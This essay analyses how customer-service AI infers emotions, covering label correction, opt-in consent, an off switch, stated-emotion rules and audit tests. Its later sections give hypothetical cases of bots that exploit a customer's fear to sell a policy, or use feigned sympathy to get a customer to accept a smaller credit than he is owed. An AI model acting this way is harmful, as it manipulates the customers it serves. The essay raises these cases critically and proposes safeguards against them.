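This reasoning depends on listeners disagreeing with one another, so it gives less protection to customers whose feelings differ from what every listener hears. This happened with most of the fear in the Dutch service chats. If a frightened customer sounds calm to everyone, D is 0, and Inoshita accepts that software may have limited authority in such cases. A better reason to let her correct the label is that the company is keeping a record about her that she has grounds to think is wrong.

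A philosophy talk at the AAP Conference (2026) raised the opposite concern, asking whether AI might become accurate enough to override what people say about their feelings, since they sometimes misjudge them. Inoshita replies that the right gives people responsibility for interpreting their own feelings, much as patients decide about their own treatment, and doesn't assume they are infallible. The objection also matters less in customer service, because the retailer can replace the sofa leg whether or not the woman is right that she isn't angry. A more practical worry is that customers will claim distress to jump the queue, but systems that prioritize angry voices already reward shouting.

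### Asking before the software listens

Under an opt-in rule, software would not estimate anyone's mood until that person agreed. *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) proposes informed, written consent for a specific purpose, fresh consent for each new purpose, and a right to withdraw. Companies would also log when and where they created each emotional record and what consent covered it. A retailer with permission to use a caller's tone to route her call could not use it to rate its staff or predict whether she would shop elsewhere.

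Under the *Guiding Principles* of The Hume Initiative, a group linked to the emotion-AI company Hume AI, a consent procedure should convey both benefits and risks in a way that is "provably understandable". A company could show this by playing the request to a few hundred callers and then asking them what the software analyses, what the company does with the result and what happens if they refuse. Judging by the American privacy survey, many existing consent forms would fail such a test.

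Consent fatigue is a serious objection. In Pondering AI's *Artificial Empathy with Ben Bland*, a 2024 podcast, the chair of the IEEE 7014 working group pointed to cookie forms, which people ignore, and said that stopping users at every system that reads emotions would be very hard. But a customer usually has an account with her bank or telecoms company, which could store her answer and apply it to every later call. Kim's proposal includes a file of preferences that software can read, so in principle other companies could use the same answer.

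Opt-in may also fail the people emotion inference is supposed to help. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act* accept that developers often intend these systems to let someone notice distress and offer help. Suppose 100 distressed people ring a company whose software would recognise distress in half of them. If only 20 have opted in, it would find about 10 instead of 50.

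The company could instead tell every caller, "If you need extra help today, press 2." If half the distressed callers pressed it, the company would also reach 50 people, without analysing anyone's voice. It could also follow the Dutch regulators' draft advice and send anyone who mentions debt or a death to an employee. Some frightened callers would neither press 2 nor mention debt or a death, but the software would probably have missed many of them too.

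Threats of suicide are different, since a person in immediate danger cannot be expected to have opted in beforehand. Winters and colleagues make a suitable exception by excluding safety checks from their definition of profiling. An opt-in rule could also exclude these checks, as long as the company used the results only to get help.

### An off switch

Another design leaves emotion inference on by default but lets the customer turn it off without losing any service. This is easy when a classifier infers the emotions, since it is a separate program, but a language model has no separate part for inferring emotions that could be removed.

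*Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is an experimental voice assistant that accepts an optional line of text with two numbers for the user's mood, one for how positive it is and one for how aroused. A camera, a heart sensor or the user can supply the numbers. During training, the researchers left the line out of a third of the emotional examples so that the model would learn to work without it. When the line is missing, the model infers mood from the user's words and voice. Turning off the sensors therefore doesn't stop the assistant from responding to mood.

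Models without such a control also respond to mood. On emotional speech, the general-purpose voice model Qwen3-Omni scored 4.69 for empathy, compared with 4.74 for Sympatheia. Qwen3-Omni was also the judge, which may have raised its own score, but the five other models in the comparison still scored between 3.5 and 4.1.

A company can still switch off most of what matters to a customer.

| What the system does | Can the company turn it off? |
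|---|---|
| Labels the customer's emotion | Yes |
| Stores the label or shows it to employees | Yes |
| Uses the label to choose a queue, refund or offer | Yes |
| Reacts to tone of voice | Yes, by giving the model only a transcript |
| Reacts to the mood in the customer's words | Only partly, by instructing the model to stay neutral |

The company or an auditor would have to test the last row. With the switch off, they could send the bot several hundred pairs of messages that state the same facts, one calm and one furious. If 30% of the furious messages and 20% of the calm ones got refunds, the switch would not be working, even if there were no emotion labels in the system.

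Companies also need to take care that customers can turn the analysis off "without losing any service." If the telecoms company moves angry customers up the queue, the man loses that advantage when he turns the analysis off. The company could let him mark his problem as urgent himself, or order the queue by how long each customer has been without internet.

### Responding only to what customers say

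A stricter design would respond only to what a customer states outright, and ignore tone and implied mood. Dindar and colleagues' interface already lets users describe or select their own emotion, although they built it to improve empathy, not to limit inference.

The man never writes that he is angry, so under this rule the bot would have no emotion to respond to, but the nine days and the full bill would still justify a refund. The widow's message that her husband has died would also be enough for the shop to cancel his order and stop sending him letters. The rule would work less well for customers who only hint at their feelings. Someone who asks three times whether a payment will definitely arrive by Friday may be frightened about rent, and a good clerk would notice. The bot could at least ask, "Is there a deadline you're worried about?", without assuming how the customer feels.

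The rule would not prevent exploitation, because people also state their fears. After the burgled woman told her insurer's bot "I'm so frightened", the bot could use her fear to sell her an expensive policy without inferring anything. Any version of the rule should therefore let a company use a stated emotion to help the customer but not to choose, time or word a sales offer.

### When the software only sounds caring

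Customers can't use a right to see, correct or reject an emotion label if the software never makes one. Bland argued in 2024 that rules on emotion recognition miss the implicit empathy of language models, which can respond to an angry person without reporting "40% anger". *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) develops this criticism. According to its abstract, legal definitions such as the AI Act's grew out of objections to crude emotion labels, while newer systems may empathise without labels, either by design or as a side effect of how they work. The paper proposes ethical standards to cover what those definitions miss.

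Lawmakers have since paid more attention to emulated empathy, notably in China's Interim Measures and New York's companion law. But those laws mostly leave out customer service, so the criticism still largely holds there.

Suppose the telecoms bot replies to the man, "Nine days is awful. I'd be furious too," and offers him a credit of EUR 10 when the company's rules entitle him to EUR 30. He feels that someone is on his side and accepts. The bot has not classified him, stored anything about his mood or told him a false price. Its sympathy may have cost him EUR 20, but no right over emotion inference would give him grounds to complain.

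Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feeling Machines* that people can become deeply attached to AI even when they know it is a machine, so disclosure would not necessarily help. They recommend limiting the AI's emotional expression where users are vulnerable.

A limit on emulated empathy could easily go too far. Banning polite phrases such as "I'm sorry about the delay" would annoy customers without protecting them. A narrower rule could allow polite phrases but ban claims to feelings the bot doesn't have, such as "I'd be furious too", and ban sympathetic wording in messages that refuse a request or make an offer. Companies could also let customers choose how emotional the bot sounds. Bland likes this idea but thinks it would complicate the design.

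The company could test whether a sympathetic bot costs its customers money by giving a random half of them a plain-spoken one and comparing the credits each group accepts with the credits they are owed under the company's rules. It probably already runs similar tests to see which wording sells more.
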